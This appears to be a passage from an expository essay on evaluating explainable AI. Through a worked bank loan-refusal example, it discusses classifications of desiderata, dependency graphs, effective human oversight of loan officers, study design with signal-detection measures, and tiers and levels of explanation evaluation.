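Satisfying one demand can make another harder to satisfy. *Information as a double-edged sword* (Langer, König and Fitili, 2018) studied job applicants' reactions to new selection technology. Participants who received extra information about an automated selection system found it more transparent but accepted it less. A regulator might count that as a success, but a company that wanted people to use the system might not.

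Transparency can also make a system easier to manipulate. The 2021 paper gives the example of a personnel selection test that stops working once candidates know how to game it. A loan applicant who knew the bank's formula could move debts into a partner's name before applying. This would raise their score without making them more likely to repay.

Some demands may not deserve to be met. Drivers will probably want a self-driving car to put their survival first in a crash, and that may be neither morally nor legally defensible. Langer and colleagues want ethicists and lawyers to examine a demand before anyone designs an explanation to satisfy it. They offer no rule for settling conflicts and recommend judging case by case. That's reasonable, but the bank should decide before it runs a study, because otherwise it can pick whichever goal the results support.

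### What a demand constrains, what it is for and what justifies it

We can know who is making a demand without knowing what has to change. To make this clearer, *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (Zhang, Wang and Hermanns, 2026) classifies desiderata on three axes. The paper draws heavily on the 2021 model, which Hermanns also worked on, so the two aren't independent.

Their first axis, the target, is what a desideratum constrains. It can be the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, a person or an institution. For example, safety constrains the AI system, while accountability depends on an institution's procedures. Zhang and colleagues warn against trying to repair a biased system through its explanations, because this confuses the system people want to judge with the explanations they use to judge it.

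They also list robustness twice, once for AI systems and once for explanations. If there were a rounding error in someone's income, a robust scoring model wouldn't reverse its decision, and a robust explanation wouldn't switch the main reason from debt to postcode. A bank could easily have one kind of robustness without the other, so an engineer asked for "robustness" would need to find out which kind was meant.

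The second axis is the purpose of the demand: gaining knowledge, guiding action, protecting people from harm, shaping their experience, or meeting moral and legal norms. An engineer may want a faithful explanation to learn how a model works, while a manager may want one to help win users' trust. To check whether the explanation served its purpose, the engineer would compare it with the model, and the manager would ask the users.

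The third axis is the justification. A descriptive justification rests on something measurable or provable, such as accuracy. An instrumental justification treats a property, such as the intuitiveness of an explanation, as a means to an end. Normative justifications appeal to ethical or social commitments, such as respect for autonomy. Meta-normative justifications concern which other demands are legitimate and how far they extend. Zhang and colleagues include legal compliance and informed consent in this last group. The axis is meant to stop people from trading unlike things against each other without an argument. If dropping postcode risk made the bank's predictions 1% less accurate, the accuracy figures alone couldn't show whether the bank should drop it.

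Faithfulness is fairly easy to classify. It constrains the explanation method, mainly serves knowledge, and has a descriptive justification to the extent that a test can measure faithfulness. Trust constrains a person's state of mind. Zhang and colleagues say its purposes are to shape users' attitudes and to make deploying a system legitimate. Its justification is harder to classify, but it seems instrumental when a bank wants officers to use good advice, and normative when the question is whether the bank should use the system at all.

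Fairness is the hardest goal to classify. In a worked example, Zhang and colleagues treat it as a constraint on the AI system that protects people from discrimination and, secondarily, guides changes to the model. They call its justification meta-normative because some mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, so someone has to decide which takes precedence. Yet they use fairness as one of their examples of an ordinary normative demand when they introduce the justification axis. Their full table has an entry for fairness under all 14 categories, covering every target, purpose and justification.

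The grades of strong, intermediate or weak make the table more informative, but a bank that looked up "fairness" in it would still not learn what to do. This is most likely because the papers behind the table used one word for several demands. "The formula should not penalise minority areas" clearly constrains the AI system and protects people. "An applicant should be able to tell whether their area decided the outcome" concerns an explanation and a person, and its purpose is knowledge. Both demands fit the scheme easily once someone has written them out, so it's better to classify the sentence than the word.

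The classification depends heavily on its authors' judgment. They searched Google Scholar for terms such as "desiderata" and "interpretability", merged overlapping labels, and derived the three axes from what they found. Working across computer science and philosophy, they then rated how strongly each desideratum belonged to each category and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. Agreement among a few people after discussion doesn't show that another group would reach the same answers.

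Zhang and colleagues support the five purposes by noting that Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective human oversight fit the same headings. This is weak evidence, because Zhang and colleagues did the fitting themselves. They first call their assignments replicable, but later accept that the framework is "inherently interpretive", that other classifications could be equally valid, and that nobody has tested the framework on a large scale. It seems best to use the axes as a checklist for finding ambiguities, and not to cite the table as proof that fairness or trust belongs in a particular category.

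### What people do with the information

Even when it is clear who wants an explanation and which part of the system it should cover, it may still be unclear what anyone will do with it. In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers. The doctors imagined using an AI system to choose a drug dose, and the teachers to place students in computer science courses. Each looked at a mock-up and described what they would do with the information on it and what else they would want to know.

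The resulting catalogue links 12 categories of information to 60 actions. Thirteen actions, such as correcting data, take place within the system, and 17, such as consulting a colleague, take place outside it. Mansi and colleagues call the other 30, such as comparing the output with other knowledge, "mental state actions". A second researcher re-coded 160 of the 737 quotations, and the two coders' agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa to correct for chance, was 83.5%.

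Two of the categories suit the loan letter well. "User Variables" covers a person's own data and how that data relates to the output. Participants used it to understand what had influenced a recommendation, recognise their options and discuss the recommendation with others. "Alternative Outcomes with the Model" covers how different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does. Participants wanted it to help them change a decision or ask for help.

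A third category, "Pathways for System Support", covers how to report a problem and what will happen next. It led to more actions outside the system than any other category. One teacher said they would lose faith in a system if it took a semester to correct a prediction. An applicant who spots a wrong debt figure will need to know whom to contact, and feature attributions don't include that information.

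Mental state actions made up about 82% of the actions that Mansi and colleagues counted. The researchers have good reason to include these, since people usually think before they act. But the category also covers trusting a system more, which one doctor offered as an action while admitting "that's not an active verb". A persuasive but false explanation could also increase trust. To find out whether its letter works, the bank should choose an action that is correct in some cases and mistaken in others.

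Mansi and colleagues describe their findings as formative. The interviews recorded what people said they would do, and nobody interviewed was a lender or a loan applicant. All 14 would also have been users, as the table above defines the term. Applicants have less power over the system than users do, and may be able to take fewer actions.

The participants also didn't distinguish between the AI model, its explanation and the rest of the interface. An applicant who complains that "the system is unfair" could therefore mean the formula, the letter or the complaints department. The bank can't expect applicants to specify which one they mean, so its researchers will have to ask.

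### A specification for the loan refusal

These ideas combine into a six-line template. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) organises the design of explanations around similar questions of who, what and how. The version below adds a line for failure, because a demand can be tested only if something could fail to meet it. It covers two people who might both ask the bank for fairness.

| | Refused applicant | Regulator's official |
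|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | An affected party with no training in statistics | A regulator who can read the formula and analyse data |
| Decision to be made | Whether to seek a review on the ground that postcode risk changed the outcome | Whether to order the bank to stop using postcode risk |
| Property at issue | Whether the formula would have approved the same person in an area of average risk | Whether using the rating unjustifiably lowers approval rates for a minority |
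| Information given | The four inputs in plain words, their contributions, the total, the approval threshold and how to request a review | The formula, and approval and repayment rates by group, with approval rates recalculated without the rating |
| Action expected | Seek a review on this ground if the rating changed the outcome, and not otherwise | Order a change if the rating does unjustified harm, and not otherwise |
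| Sign of failure | Applicants miss cases where the rating was decisive, or blame it where it wasn't | The official leaves a harmful rating in place, or bans a harmless one |

The applicant needs an explanation of one decision, while the official needs information about the system as a whole. Langer and colleagues expect this difference between affected parties and regulators in general. The official also needs statistics that no explanation of the model could supply, so the bank shouldn't promise to satisfy both people with one letter.

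The line for information should use words the reader knows. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) describe a loan refusal that cites low "income", which is clear, and low "character", which isn't. With 1,440 participants, they developed questionnaires in which people rate how well they think they understand each input. The bank could use one to find out whether "postcode risk" needs rewording. Since the questionnaires measure only perceived understanding, the bank should also ask a few applicants what they think the phrase means.

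The two applicants described earlier make good test cases for the first column. Postcode risk took 1 point off both scores. It decided the outcome for the applicant with a debt of 0.5, but the one with a debt of 1 would have scored −1.5 in an area of average risk and still missed the threshold. Under this specification, only the applicant with the smaller debt has grounds for review. Someone who saw only the −1 for postcode couldn't tell the two cases apart, so the letter has to include the total and the threshold.

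## Ordering the demands and deriving a task from them

Before the bank tests whether its letter helps applicants judge the role of their postcode, it has to get several other things right. For example, the contributions in the letter must match the formula, and applicants must know what "postcode risk" means. If the contributions are wrong, a study of how well applicants understand them will waste money.

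*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, which also supplied the three axes of target, purpose and justification, gives a method for this kind of ordering. Zhang, Wang and Hermanns think researchers too often treat desiderata as independent and expect explanations to satisfy all of them at once. They propose drawing a dependency structure, a graph that shows which desiderata must be satisfied before others can be pursued. Experts then judge how feasible each desideratum is and turn the gaps into research tasks.

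### The three steps

To draw the graph, experts choose a few end goals, preferably from a concrete scenario, and search a list of known desiderata for others relevant to those goals. Then they connect the desiderata with arrows. An arrow from A to B means that pursuing B makes sense only after A is satisfied, but not that A causes or guarantees B. The experts revise the graph until they agree on it.

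For the bank's letter, one arrow would run from faithfulness to understanding, because an applicant can't learn how the formula works from a letter that misreports it. An arrow from faithfulness to trust is more doubtful, because an applicant can feel trust without a faithful letter, although justified trust requires one. As with the three axes, it helps to write out each demand in full before drawing the arrows.

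The next step is to judge feasibility on four criteria. The table applies them to two demands on the letter.

| Criterion | "The contributions match the formula" | "Applicants understand the letter" |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly defined | Yes | Not yet: it could mean recalling the reasons or predicting other decisions |
| Formalised | Yes: each contribution equals weight times value | No |
| Implementable | Yes: a program can calculate them | No known method guarantees it |
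| Measurable | Yes: anyone with the formula can redo the sum | Only after the bank chooses a definition |

A desideratum that meets all four criteria is "operationalizable", and so are the matching contributions. A desideratum is "mechanism-dependent" if it first requires something new, such as an explanation method, an interface or an institutional procedure. "Downstream" desiderata are higher-level goals that may stay out of reach until those mechanisms exist. Zhang and colleagues stress that low feasibility doesn't make a desideratum invalid.

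The "downstream" label seems to describe where a goal sits in the graph more than how feasible it is. In the oversight case below, performance counts as downstream, although a bank can already measure how many of its borrowers repay.

In the last step, the experts ask what is missing and which discipline could supply it. They focus on the mechanism-dependent desiderata, because new work on those could make the end goals achievable.

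### What a person needs to oversee a system

The first worked case is human oversight, which the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | A loan officer who lacks it |
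|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Can click "disagree", but the bank ignores the click |
| Epistemic access | Knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | Can reverse refusals, but can't tell which ones are mistaken |
| Self-control | Can choose an action and carry it out | Has reviewed files for nine hours and no longer takes them in |
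| Fitting intentions | Wants to reduce the risk, while giving other interests suitable weight | Cares only about a bonus for closing files quickly |

On this account, the first three conditions make someone morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An officer whose clicks have no effect is therefore not morally responsible for a mistaken refusal, even if the job description assigns that responsibility. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that the most serious way oversight can go wrong is by giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do it.

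Explanations can help with only part of this. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight and match each with the conditions it usually affects. Making a system easier to understand improves only epistemic access, whereas training the overseer can improve all four conditions. Accountability can help or hinder oversight, because an officer who has to justify each override may pay closer attention or may stop overriding to avoid the paperwork.

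Intentions are the hardest condition to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on job design, accepts that designers may not be able to stop someone with bad intentions. It suggests that good intentions could at least be more likely if the work is motivating and satisfying.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because it varies with the setting. That's sensible for a general definition, but it gives a bank no standard to test against. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. A bank could use this definition to test whether its oversight works and, if it doesn't, use the four conditions to find out why.

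### The oversight case and its six sub-tasks

Zhang and colleagues want explanations to help people reject malicious inputs and correct the system's errors. They name two end goals, responsibility and performance. To support responsibility, they translate the four conditions into six demands on explanations: understandability, contextualization (fitting the explanation to the situation), actionability, efficiency, effectiveness and controllability. With the prerequisites added, the graph contains 17 desiderata.

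In the graph, better performance depends on security and safety, which depend on the robustness of the AI system, which depends on the robustness of the explanations.

They judge that several of the 17 desiderata can be operationalized. For example, researchers can test faithfulness by altering inputs, and can monitor a system with anomaly detection or estimates of its uncertainty. But the techniques may not be compatible. Feature attributions serve most of the desiderata, while concept-based methods are better suited to actionability. They derive six sub-tasks from the remaining gaps.

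| Gap | Sub-task |
|---|---|
| Explanations lack the causal structure that chronology requires | Develop methods that preserve the order and causes of events |
| Few methods support "distinction" | Separate relevant factors from irrelevant ones |
| Techniques for different desiderata may conflict | Build frameworks that reconcile them |
| Effectiveness and contextualization have no precise definition | Define measurable criteria and validate them with psychological studies |
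| People may not understand existing explanations or be able to use them | Design interfaces for real settings |
| Nobody knows much about how explanations affect security and safety | Investigate how explanations could improve them |

Two of these sub-tasks differ from the desiderata they came from. The paper's vocabulary defines chronology as a preference for more recent causes. A bank could satisfy that by mentioning last month's missed payment before one from five years ago, which only requires sorting by date. The sub-task is to build causal reasoning into explanation methods, which is much harder. The vocabulary also defines distinction as showing the reasoning behind a result so that someone can find the source of discrimination. The corresponding sub-task is broader. It is to separate relevant from irrelevant factors, and it doesn't mention discrimination.

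### The audit case and its four sub-tasks

The second case is an audit that a system must pass before its provider can sell it. The auditors work across organisations and over longer periods, and do not intervene in real time as a loan officer would. The end goals are legal compliance and informed consent.

In this graph, accessible and understandable explanations that help auditors discover facts about the system come before every demand on the system itself, including fairness, privacy, robustness and performance. Zhang and colleagues put these system demands in one box and the institutional demands in another. A single arrow between the boxes shows that each institutional demand depends on all the system demands.

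This is probably too strong. An applicant can give informed consent to a bank's use of a mediocre model if the bank states how often the model is wrong. Consent here requires honest information about the model's performance, whether or not that performance is good.

Most of the system demands already have established measures, but little research shows how explanations could help to demonstrate or certify them. Fairness is the main exception. Zhang and colleagues want auditors to end up with a structured report that records the assumptions, limitations and evidence behind each claim. They derive four sub-tasks:

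- help regulators turn legal and ethical norms into minimum requirements, and assess how far systems meet them
- work out which explanation techniques can reveal system properties such as privacy and robustness
- build mechanisms that extract and verify knowledge about a system's internals
- define what makes an explanation understandable and effective for auditors, and test those criteria with people

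### Which way the arrows point

According to the paper's general instructions, demands on explanations usually presuppose demands on the AI system, which in turn rest on human and institutional demands. Both worked cases use the opposite order, starting with explanations, then moving to the system, and then to people or institutions. A team that followed the instructions would therefore draw its arrows in the opposite direction from a team that copied the examples.

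The orders probably differ because the instructions describe why people want things, while the cases describe what they have to do first. The bank wants a fair formula because the law and its applicants demand one, and it wants an explanation to check the formula. It then does the work in reverse, starting with the explanation. Both orders make sense, but Zhang and colleagues define an arrow only as a prerequisite, so the order in the cases is the one to follow.

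Even that order combines two things that Langer and colleagues' 2021 model kept apart: whether a system has a property and whether someone can tell that it does. In the oversight graph, a robust AI system ultimately depends on robust explanations. But whether a rounding error in an applicant's income would reverse the bank's refusal depends on the formula and on how close the applicant is to the threshold, not on the bank's explanations. Robust explanations can only help somebody find out whether it would.

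The audit graph does seem to be about finding out whether a system meets the requirements, since Zhang and colleagues say that auditors need explanations to establish this. But it is doubtful that explanations are a prerequisite. Krishnan's auditor, who compares approval rates across groups, can learn a lot about fairness without looking inside the model. Zhang and colleagues themselves accept that most of the system properties can be measured without explanations.

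A bank that draws such a graph should therefore label each arrow with a claim that someone can check, such as "The officer needs faithful contributions to tell whether debt decided the outcome." Readers can then also ask whether the officer could find this out another way.

Like the classification, the graphs rest on judgment and lack large-scale testing, so Zhang and colleagues suggest asking other experts to draw or annotate graphs. If several groups given the same scenario drew mostly the same arrows, that would be reassuring, although experts can share a mistake. A more convincing experiment would be to give some loan officers subtly unfaithful explanations and see whether their decisions get worse. If they don't, the arrow from faithfulness to good decisions is wrong, at least for that job.

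### One task, carried through for a loan officer

The paper promises to break large questions into units that researchers can benchmark and solve, but none of its ten sub-tasks specifies a dataset, a measure or a threshold. The sub-tasks are research programmes, and a large laboratory could spend ten years on the one that investigates how explanations might improve security. They are useful to a funding agency deciding which disciplines to bring together, but a bank couldn't carry out any of them in the near future.

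The sub-task on defining effectiveness is worth developing further. For a loan officer who reviews the model's refusals, "effective" has to mean good at catching a particular kind of error.

Unfairness between groups is a poor first choice. Gaube and colleagues point out that some problems appear only across many decisions, and an officer sees one file at a time. There may also be no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses an AI system that selects four of ten men and three of ten women for job interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which signals unfairness by its provider's standard, although one more interview for a woman would have removed the gap. The overseer may have to decide whether the difference is unfair.

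A wrong debt figure is easier to judge. If the bank statements in the original applicant's file show a debt of 0 instead of the recorded 1, the refusal was a mistake. If they show 0.5, the corrected score is −1 and the applicant is still refused.

The best precedent for participants and materials is an experiment with 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked each professional to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had already played a game in which they received money and decided how much to pay back. The bankers' pay depended on what one of their chosen applicants had repaid, so they had a reason to choose well.

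About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others saw advice from an AI system, with a grade for each of the applicant's characteristics produced by LIME, an explanation method that fits a simple approximation around a single case. The advice came from either a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality or a generic model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

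The researchers warned people given the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Even so, these people followed its advice as often as others followed the fair model's, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to override the system. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, these are problems of intentions and epistemic access, and a list of grades was evidently not enough to solve them.

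However, the experiment can't show what the grades contributed, because everyone who received advice also received grades. The loan-officer study needs a group that receives advice without grades.

| Part of the task | Specification |
|---|---|
| Job | Send back refusals that a wrong input decided, and leave the rest |
| Participants | 189 working loan officers, split at random into three groups of 63 |
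| Materials | 40 refused applications with supporting documents, at three minutes each. Ten contain an error that decided the outcome, ten contain a harmless error and 20 contain none |
| Explanation | The contribution of each input |
| Measure | The share of the ten mistaken refusals that officers send back, and the share of the 30 sound ones |
| Comparison | One group sees the inputs, score and threshold but no contributions. Another sees these plus an automatic list of mismatches between the inputs and the documents |
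| Pass mark | Officers with the explanation send back at least 80% of mistaken refusals and at most 5% of sound ones, and catch clearly more mistakes than officers who see only the inputs, score and threshold |

The explanation group sees the same inputs, score and threshold as the plainest group, plus the contributions. The contributions could help because three minutes isn't long enough to check everything. In a file that scored −2.5, debt took off 3 points and years in job added half a point, so an officer would do well to check debt first. The harmless errors are included so that officers can't succeed by sending back every file with a discrepancy.

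The group size comes from a rough calculation. If the share of mistakes caught has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across officers, 63 officers per group give about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups.

There are two measures because an officer could catch every mistake by sending back all 40 files. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose treating oversight as signal detection, a branch of psychology that separates the ability to notice something from the readiness to raise an alarm. Its usual measure of ability is

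d′ = z(share of mistakes caught) − z(share of sound cases sent back)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. An officer who catches 80% and wrongly sends back 5% has a d′ of about 2.5. If the officer catches 80% but sends back 40% of sound cases, it falls to about 1.1.

The pass mark should be based on the consequences of both kinds of error. If the bank refuses 10,000 people a year and a wrong input decides 1% of those refusals, officers who just pass would catch 80 of the 100 mistakes and send back 495 of the 9,900 sound refusals. At 20 minutes per file, rechecking all 575 would take about 190 hours, or 2.4 hours for each mistake corrected. Many regulators would consider that a small amount of time. If officers sent back 20% of sound refusals, rechecking would take nearly 690 hours.

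Somebody has to set these numbers before the study starts. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards a company could present almost any arrangement as compliant, especially in hindsight. They compare such experiments with checklists, which are far cheaper. But a bank could truthfully tick "the officer has received adequate training" for an officer who never catches a mistake. They suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer.

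Passing the test would not show that oversight works in the bank's branches. A quarter of the test files contain a decisive error, compared with 1% in this imagined bank, and people tend to stop checking a system that is nearly always right. The study also gives officers a working button and no sales targets, so it tests their epistemic access and mostly assumes that the other three conditions are met.

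### Starting from a use case

The dependency graph contributed surprisingly little to this design. It identified "effectiveness" as undefined, but the participants, materials and pass mark all came from thinking about one officer's job. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, recommend starting with the job, and compare explanation methods to medical diagnostics. An X-ray helps to find a broken bone, but nobody expects it to give a general understanding of the patient's health.

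Their workflow begins with a researcher and a user narrowing a broad goal to a "target use case". In their hypothetical example, a data scientist wants to debug a model that identifies objects in photographs. "Debugging" is too vague, so the pair narrow it to finding misleading correlations, and then to cases where two objects usually appear together. The model might be relying on tennis players to detect tennis rackets. Reliance on objects that rarely appear together counts as a different use case because it is harder to spot.

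The pair then check whether simpler tools solve the problem, and choose a method only if they don't. The loan-officer study includes the mismatch list for this reason. If officers with the list catch as many mistakes as officers with the contributions, the bank hardly needs an explanation for this job.

Chen and colleagues also warn against using a method for a purpose it wasn't designed for. For example, someone might read SHAP values as the slopes of a simple approximation, but SHAP doesn't guarantee that they are. The second loan applicant's debt of 0.5 contributes −1.5 to the score. Someone who read this value as a slope would conclude that paying off one unit of debt raises the score by 1.5, but it actually raises the score by 3.

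The researchers first test the method in a simulation. They build some datasets in which the two objects appear together unusually often and some in which they don't, then check which of the resulting models rely on the misleading object. A program scores how much weight each explanation puts on that object. Finally, data scientists use the explanations to identify the faulty models. If the method fails, comparing the program's scores with the data scientists' results can help show whether the fault lies in the explanations or in how people use them.

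A similar simulation would be a cheap first step for the bank. A program could check the input with the most negative contribution in each of the 40 files and count how many decisive errors it finds. If it finds only three of the ten, the bank should probably improve the explanation before recruiting 189 loan officers.

Starting from a use case works best when somebody can describe their problem and knows what a good result looks like. Chen and colleagues chose a data scientist for their example partly because data scientists understand both the model and the subject. An applicant refused by a bank may not know that the bank rates postcodes, so may not think to ask about them. Starting from a use case is also difficult when a law requires "informed consent" and nobody has decided who should be able to do what.

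In those situations, the dependency graph is a better place to start. It can help lawyers, psychologists and engineers see that they are waiting for one another, and it shows a team which prerequisites to check after a study fails. If loan officers did no better with the contributions, the bank could check whether the contributions were faithful, whether the officers understood them, and whether they had time to act on them.

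### Building up evidence in tiers

Both approaches start from what people want, whereas Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, start from an explanation method and ask how much evidence supports it. Their framework, TRUST, has five tiers. The lowest, taken from a 2019 scheme by Murdoch and colleagues, including Yu, requires predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevance.

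| Tier | What it demands | For the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task-aligned foundations | The model predicts well, the explanation reflects the model, and the information is useful to a particular person | The formula predicts repayment in every major group, the contributions match it, and officers can use them |
| 2. Rigorous grounding | Independent experts review the output, ideally without knowing which examples are decoys | Experienced underwriters review real and scrambled explanations |
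| 3. Unifying understanding | Small changes don't alter the explanation, and everyone reads its terms in the same way | "Risk" means the same to the officer and the engineer |
| 4. Scope transferability | The method works on dozens of varied datasets, and in settings where researchers know the right answer | Other lenders test it on other products |
| 5. Targeted validation | Someone acts on the explanation in the real world and the outcome confirms it | Some branches use the explanations for a year and correct more mistakes than the rest |

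The best of the four methods that Sanchez and Yu grade is iterative random forest, which combines many decision trees and keeps the combinations of inputs that recur reliably. In a study of an inherited heart condition, it suggested five genes or gene interactions, and laboratory experiments confirmed four of them. This is unusually strong evidence for an explanation method, even with only five cases. In a study of fruit flies, 16 of the 20 leading pairs matched published experiments. This is also encouraging, but the fifth tier demands a forward-looking test, and these experiments had already been done.

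The grades deserve some caution. Yu helped develop all four methods, and developing iterative random forest inspired the framework, so it's not surprising that this method received the best grades. The grades are "robust", "partial" and "unaddressed", with no numerical cut-offs.

A method can also rate higher in the top tier than in the tiers below it. Generative causal testing, which produces hypotheses about what activates particular brain regions, is rated "robust" in the top tier but only "partial" in the four below. Researchers tested its hypotheses by playing specially written stories to people in brain scanners. A neuroscientist may well care more about a confirmed prediction than about whether the explanation faithfully described the model it came from.

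An applicant who wants to contest a refusal has the opposite priorities. The explanation must describe the bank's model correctly, and it may be most valuable when the model predicts badly. If the model were useless at predicting repayment, its explanations would fail the predictive part of Tier 1, but the applicant's lawyer would still want a faithful account of how it works. Sanchez and Yu intend the framework to support people who challenge decisions, but its emphasis on predictive accuracy suits scientific discovery better.

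The tiers are most useful for comparing established methods, especially when someone can test what an explanation suggests. A company selling one explanation tool to fifty banks should expect questions about other datasets and field results. A single bank with one formula has little reason to test its explanations on dozens of datasets and would learn more from the study with 189 loan officers.

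## Choosing a test and checking that it measures the goal

The loan-officer study is expensive. Each of the 189 officers would spend two hours on the files, for a total of 378 hours, and the bank would have to repeat much of the work for every explanation method it wanted to compare. Testing with members of the public would cost less, and using a computer program would cost even less, but a cheaper test is useful only if it would lead the bank to choose the same explanation method.

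### Three levels of evaluation

In application-grounded evaluation, the most expensive level Doshi-Velez and Kim describe, experts do the real job or a shortened version of it, as the loan officers would. Researchers have to find and pay these experts, but the test measures what the researchers care about. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones that people write, so the bank could give some officers an experienced underwriter's notes.

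In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simpler task. They might pick the better of two explanations, say what change would make the model give a different answer, or use an explanation to predict the model's output. The last of these measures simulatability. Lay people are easier to recruit than loan officers and cost less.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a program, without human participants, to measure a formal property of an explanation, such as how few inputs it mentions. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have validated the property. They also allow it when a method is immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical. The exemption for immature methods is too broad to exclude much, because most papers in the field propose a new method.

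Suppose the bank's program ranks letters with fewer reasons higher. For the applicant with a debt of 0.5, the top-ranked letter would mention only debt, even though the postcode rating decided the outcome. If the goal is to help people notice when the postcode rating decided the outcome, this ranking is wrong.

To link the levels, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and the measured performance in each cell. Researchers could then look for patterns, such as which methods suit quick decisions, though Doshi-Velez and Kim admit that filling in the cells would be expensive. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to treat the relevance of each automatic measure as a hypothesis and test it separately for each task.

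The bank could do this on a small scale. If its officers had already tried six explanation formats, it could check whether the program ranked the formats in the same order as the officers' results. If so, the program would be a reasonable way to screen a seventh. Two unrelated rankings of six formats would match exactly only one time in 720, compared with one time in six for three formats. The bank should repeat the check if designers start optimising for the program's score, because they may find ways to raise it that don't help officers.

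A simplified task for lay people needs a similar check. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest several features that might have to match the real job, including the time available, the person's expertise, and whether they need to understand one decision or the whole model. For example, students with unlimited time could do very well with a long explanation that an officer with three minutes couldn't finish.

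### Testing the information, the understanding and the result

Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, classify tests by what they measure rather than by who takes part. Their three categories follow the 2021 model they both worked on, in which information leads to understanding, and understanding leads to a satisfied desideratum.

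The bank could test the information by checking that the contributions match the formula, or by asking officers whether the list has enough detail. It could test understanding by asking officers which input mattered most in a particular file. It would test the final result by counting the mistaken refusals that officers send back.

None of these tests is enough alone. An officer can receive accurate information without understanding it. People who say they understand a system sometimes give wrong answers when questioned about it. A test of the final result avoids both problems but doesn't show why an explanation worked. In an example from Speith and Langer, trust rises only because an explanation makes an output look justified.

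The bank should therefore run all three tests on the same officers. If they know which inputs mattered but still miss the mistakes, a clearer list of those inputs probably won't help. If they catch more mistakes but can't say which inputs mattered, the improvement may have come from something else, such as spending longer on each file.

### One formula and five purposes

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a general formula for the final result. In slightly simplified notation, it is

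M(ξ) = E[φ(X⁺)]

Here ξ is the explanation and X is what the explanation is supposed to improve, which may be the AI system, the person, or the two working together. X⁺ is the state of X after someone has used the explanation, and φ is a score for that state. E is the average over pairs of people and AI systems from the population of interest. The value of M means little on its own, so researchers compare it across several explanations and a group that gets no explanation.

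| Purpose | What researchers score | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Model improvement | The AI system after someone has changed it | Accuracy of the scoring model after an engineer corrects it |
| Knowledge extraction | The person, working alone | How well a trainee predicts who will repay |
| Reliance calibration | The person and the AI system together | How many of an officer's final decisions are right |
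| Actionable recommendation | Whether people follow advice, times the benefit if they do | The average gain to refused applicants |
| Engagement | How much people use the system | How often customers open the bank's budgeting app |

For recommendations, researchers have to multiply whether each person follows the advice by what that person would gain from following it, and then average the results. Suppose that half of the applicants follow the bank's advice, and that half would gain £1,000 by following it while the other half would gain nothing. The average gain is £500 if the people who follow the advice are the ones who would gain from it, and zero if none of them are.

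The researcher chooses φ, and a natural choice such as plain accuracy can be a bad one. In the earlier example of 10,000 refusals a year, officers who just met the pass mark would be right in 94.9% of cases. An officer who never sent anything back would be right in 99%, because only 1% of the refusals were mistaken. If the bank used accuracy as φ, it would prefer this officer, who would catch none of the mistakes.

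Engagement has less to do with understanding than any other purpose of an explanation. A film service may be satisfied if an explanation persuades people to watch something, whether or not the explanation is true. A bank that judged its refusal letters this way would reward letters for being persuasive, even if they gave the wrong reason for the refusal.

### A worked example: blood alcohol

For knowledge extraction, Kenny and colleagues use an experiment by Greta Warren, Ruth Byrne and Mark Keane. Participants learned to make predictions about blood alcohol, which the researchers calculated with the standard Widmark equation. During training, one group saw counterfactual explanations, another saw causal explanations, and a control group saw neither. Everyone then made predictions about new cases.

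In this study, X is the participant and φ is the share of new cases they got right. The average was 63.6% after counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones, which is 4.6 and 2.4 percentage points above the control group's 59.0%.

People who saw counterfactual explanations got nearly two thirds of the cases right, but most of that success had nothing to do with the explanations. A researcher could have missed this without the control group. The two kinds of explanation differed by only 2.2 points, and Kenny and colleagues note that differences between averages in the human studies they use are not always statistically significant. The experiment also measured learning on a simplified task, so it can't establish that anyone would make better decisions about driving home.

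### How proxy tasks and ratings mislead

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested two common shortcuts for evaluating explainable AI, having people predict a system's output and asking for their opinions of the system. Neither indicated how well people performed when they used the system to make real decisions. Liao, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* that prediction tasks fail because they don't match what users need explained or how users process explanations.

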